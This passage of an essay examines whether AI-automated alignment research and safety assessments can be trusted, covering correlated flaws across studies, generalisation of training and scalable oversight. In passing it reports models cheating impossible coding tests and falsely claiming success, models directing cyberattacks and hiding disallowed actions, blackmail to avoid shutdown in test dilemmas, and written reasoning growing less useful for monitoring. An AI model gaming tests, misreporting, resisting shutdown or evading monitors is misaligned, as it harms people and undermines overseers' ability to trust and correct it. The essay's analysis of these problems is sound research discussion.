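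Bowkis and colleagues support these reasons with examples, but they don't measure how AI-made and human research compare. Some of their examples come from models released earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time. They admit that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But errors have to be caught to be counted, so there can be no such figures for the errors that everybody misses.

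### Five studies with one flaw

Research can mislead even when every study in it is sound within its limits. Suppose a company initially thinks its new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The model then passes five studies that test for signs of danger. A safe model would always pass, but a dangerous one has a 20 per cent chance of passing each study, because the study might have a flaw.

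If the flaws are independent, a dangerous model passes all five studies with a probability of only 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous is now

0.1 × 0.00032 / (0.1 × 0.00032 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 28,000. But suppose all five studies rely on the same assumption, so that either all of them would catch a dangerous model or none would. A dangerous model then passes all five with a probability of 0.2, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 1 in 46. Four of the five studies have added nothing.

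Real evidence usually lies in between. The middle row of the table assumes the studies are independent, except for a 2 per cent chance that they share a flaw that lets any dangerous model through.

| How the flaws are related | Chance that a dangerous model passes all five | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Independent, except for a 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.03% | 1 in 444 |
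| Either all five are flawed or none is | 20% | 1 in 46 |

Even this small chance of a shared flaw makes the danger about 60 times as likely as it would be if the studies were independent. A thousand more studies with the same possible flaw would lower the probability of danger only from 1 in 444 to 1 in 451.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that support a model's safety but all assume that its behaviour comes from a character it has learned to play, a view close to Evans's. If that assumption is wrong, all ten may fail together. Papers could also suddenly come to share a flaw. If a new model becomes able to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out stops being good evidence at the same moment.

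Safety engineers in other fields have faced similar problems, and some draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. These networks only capture dependencies that somebody has noticed. Another option is to have an agent pick out a few key papers, leaving less to combine, but the result then depends on the agent's judgement about which papers are key.

### When a mistake comes too late to correct

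Other sciences have progressed despite a lot of bad judgement. Maxwell and his contemporaries were sure the ether existed, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics progressed because people kept testing ideas and discarding those that failed. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively.

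The decisive test of an alignment assessment may be whether the deployed system causes harm. If the assessment is too optimistic, the company deploys a dangerous system and may discover the error too late to correct it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and contrasts them with training an AI to make money. A company could start the AI with a pretend trading account, then give it a real one, and finally tell it to raise the value of a whole business by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but the risk can rise gradually, and even a reckless company would probably learn something from the last step before it went bankrupt.

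For now, companies do learn from their models' alignment failures. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what goes on inside models, now spends much of its time investigating such cases. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues applies once a single failure could be catastrophic, and its strength depends on how suddenly models reach that point. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what researchers learned from one model's failures should still apply to the next, but nobody can tell beforehand at which step it won't.

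### Searching without a reliable goal test

On the search view, a reviewer with blind spots is a bad goal test. A more powerful search will find more of the bad arguments that the reviewer accepts, so adding agents makes things worse until somebody improves the test. But researchers could also search for a better test, as long as they know the right answer in some cases and can see which tests get it right.

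The critics would say that somebody first has to decide which dangers to test for. Before Betley's discovery, a model like his could have passed every test on a carefully made list.

Neither side has reason to trust an assessment from a search with a bad test. They disagree about whether machines can do most of the work of building a good test.

### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith thinks people might come to trust automated alignment research even where results are hard to check. His 2025 essay, which helped inspire the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, proposes that companies first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment. They could then use enormous amounts of that research to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual work that experiments can't settle.

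He points out that you can evaluate a piece of work in two ways. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can read it and try to follow the arguments, or you can ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. In practice, people combine the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent.

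Automated researchers could improve both kinds of evaluation. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to arrive at the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test ways to help those people. They could train models on text up to a certain date and have them forecast what happened next. In each case somebody knows the right answer, so the researchers can tell which evaluation methods work.

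To learn how far to trust the AI itself, researchers could record how it behaves in a huge range of situations and study the reasoning behind its work. But written reasoning is becoming less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Researchers can still look for evidence inside the network, but they'll need better tools.

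Carlsmith argues that using AI to make AI trustworthy need not be circular. You can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics yourself, and you may likewise be able to build one that makes great conceptual advances in alignment without making them first. He is also somewhat reassured that companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies have trouble evaluating its work too, which gives them good reason to solve the problem. But he admits that these companies can usually get it wrong and try again.

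More importantly, Carlsmith concedes that the safety case for such an AI is "ultimately, at least in part, a conceptual project", because someone has to put many kinds of evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues think people and agents will get this task wrong. So Carlsmith's plan needs at least one good judgement of this kind before it can supply the tools for improving such judgements. He is cautiously optimistic that people can manage it without much AI help. That seems reasonable for the first such AI, when the evidence is still of a kind that people are used to, but less so for its successors.

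### The claim that nothing is missing

In the replies to the essay, one reader objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after releasing them, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two results and conclude that biology is messy. According to the reader, one of the studies had measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, and assumed that this was the same as the reabsorption time. If ordinary science needs insights like this one, training an AI on experimental results alone won't make it a good scientist unless it also happens to pick up the conceptual skill.

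Carlsmith answered that the example isn't conceptual research in his sense. It may take clever conceptual thinking to suspect that the two studies measured different things, but a biologist can then test that idea.

The reader wasn't satisfied, because he could usually check an AI's claim that an analysis was missing something specific, but not its claim that nothing was missing. Carlsmith thought this problem was no worse in alignment than elsewhere, since an AI asked for better ways to train models could also fail to mention its best idea.

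The reader has the stronger argument about safety assessments. A safety assessment is largely a claim that nobody has overlooked a serious danger, so an omission can make the whole assessment wrong. By comparison, overlooking a better way to train a model only makes the model slightly worse.

### Does training carry over to harder cases?

There are two main proposals for getting agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and rely on what they learn carrying over to the harder tasks, which is called *generalisation*. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably mark its designs, so it is trained to predict how models will score on existing honesty tests, which anyone can mark. In learning to predict well, it might learn what makes models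 honest or dishonest, and so become good at designing experiments too.

It might instead have learned only how models behave on those tests, including the tests' flaws. You would have to judge the experiments it designs to find out which, and we are assuming you can't.

Carlsmith suggests testing whether an AI trained on easier problems does well on harder ones. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. The result is some evidence of how it would do on the third. Another reader replied that an AI could pass this test by learning what looks right to people. That mostly matches what is right at the first two levels, but it may not at the third, where people couldn't tell the difference.

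Researchers can at least measure how far an AI's good behaviour generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of cases across three such dilemmas.

The company trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. With 30 million tokens of these, the rate of misbehaviour on the test only fell to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data. But training directly on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, which leaves the company with a model that has much the same problem and a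 test that no longer detects it.

The model did better when it was trained instead on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI isn't tempted to do anything itself. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the dilemmas as it had with 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and it did better on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

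Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In another experiment, such training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These encouraging results came from people asking why the training had failed instead of just adding more of it. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would still do something catastrophic. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training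 generalises remarkably well even though much of it doesn't. So far, people mostly have to try a training method to find out whether it will generalise.

That is a problem for the first proposal. Kutasov and colleagues could tell good training from bad because they had an audit that the training hadn't targeted. Nobody has such an audit for a task like judging what fifty studies show about a new model. A model that would never blackmail anyone can also still have poor judgement, for example by counting five flawed studies as five independent ones.

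### Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones

The other proposal is *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many versions break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers and gradually narrow their disagreement to a single point, which a person then decides.

Breaking up the question is Simon's method for ill-structured problems, but somebody still has to find the right way to do it. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, however finely someone divided it up and however many debates they listened to. He thinks work at the level of the best human researchers should be much easier to evaluate than superhuman work.

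Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to a different model. Breaking up the problem is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Their second objection is harder to answer. Debate works best when an argument is structured like a proof, where the conclusion is right if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities. In the example of the five studies, a judge could correctly conclude that a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each one, and still end up with a final risk estimate 600 times too low. The mistake is in how the results are combined, so checking the studies one at a time won't find it.

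They propose several experiments that could show whether any of this can be fixed. One is to give non-experts a task that experts can grade, with evidence that overlaps in complicated ways, and see which kinds of AI assistance bring them closer to the right answer. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score those studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer overlaps to account for. But if the original research rests on a false assumption, a condensed version that preserved its false conclusions would still get an excellent score.

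A third experiment is a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of its own agents. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many the second team misses, which nobody can do with real research. The count would be most reliable for the kinds of error people think of planting, and least reliable for the alien ones that Bowkis and colleagues fear.
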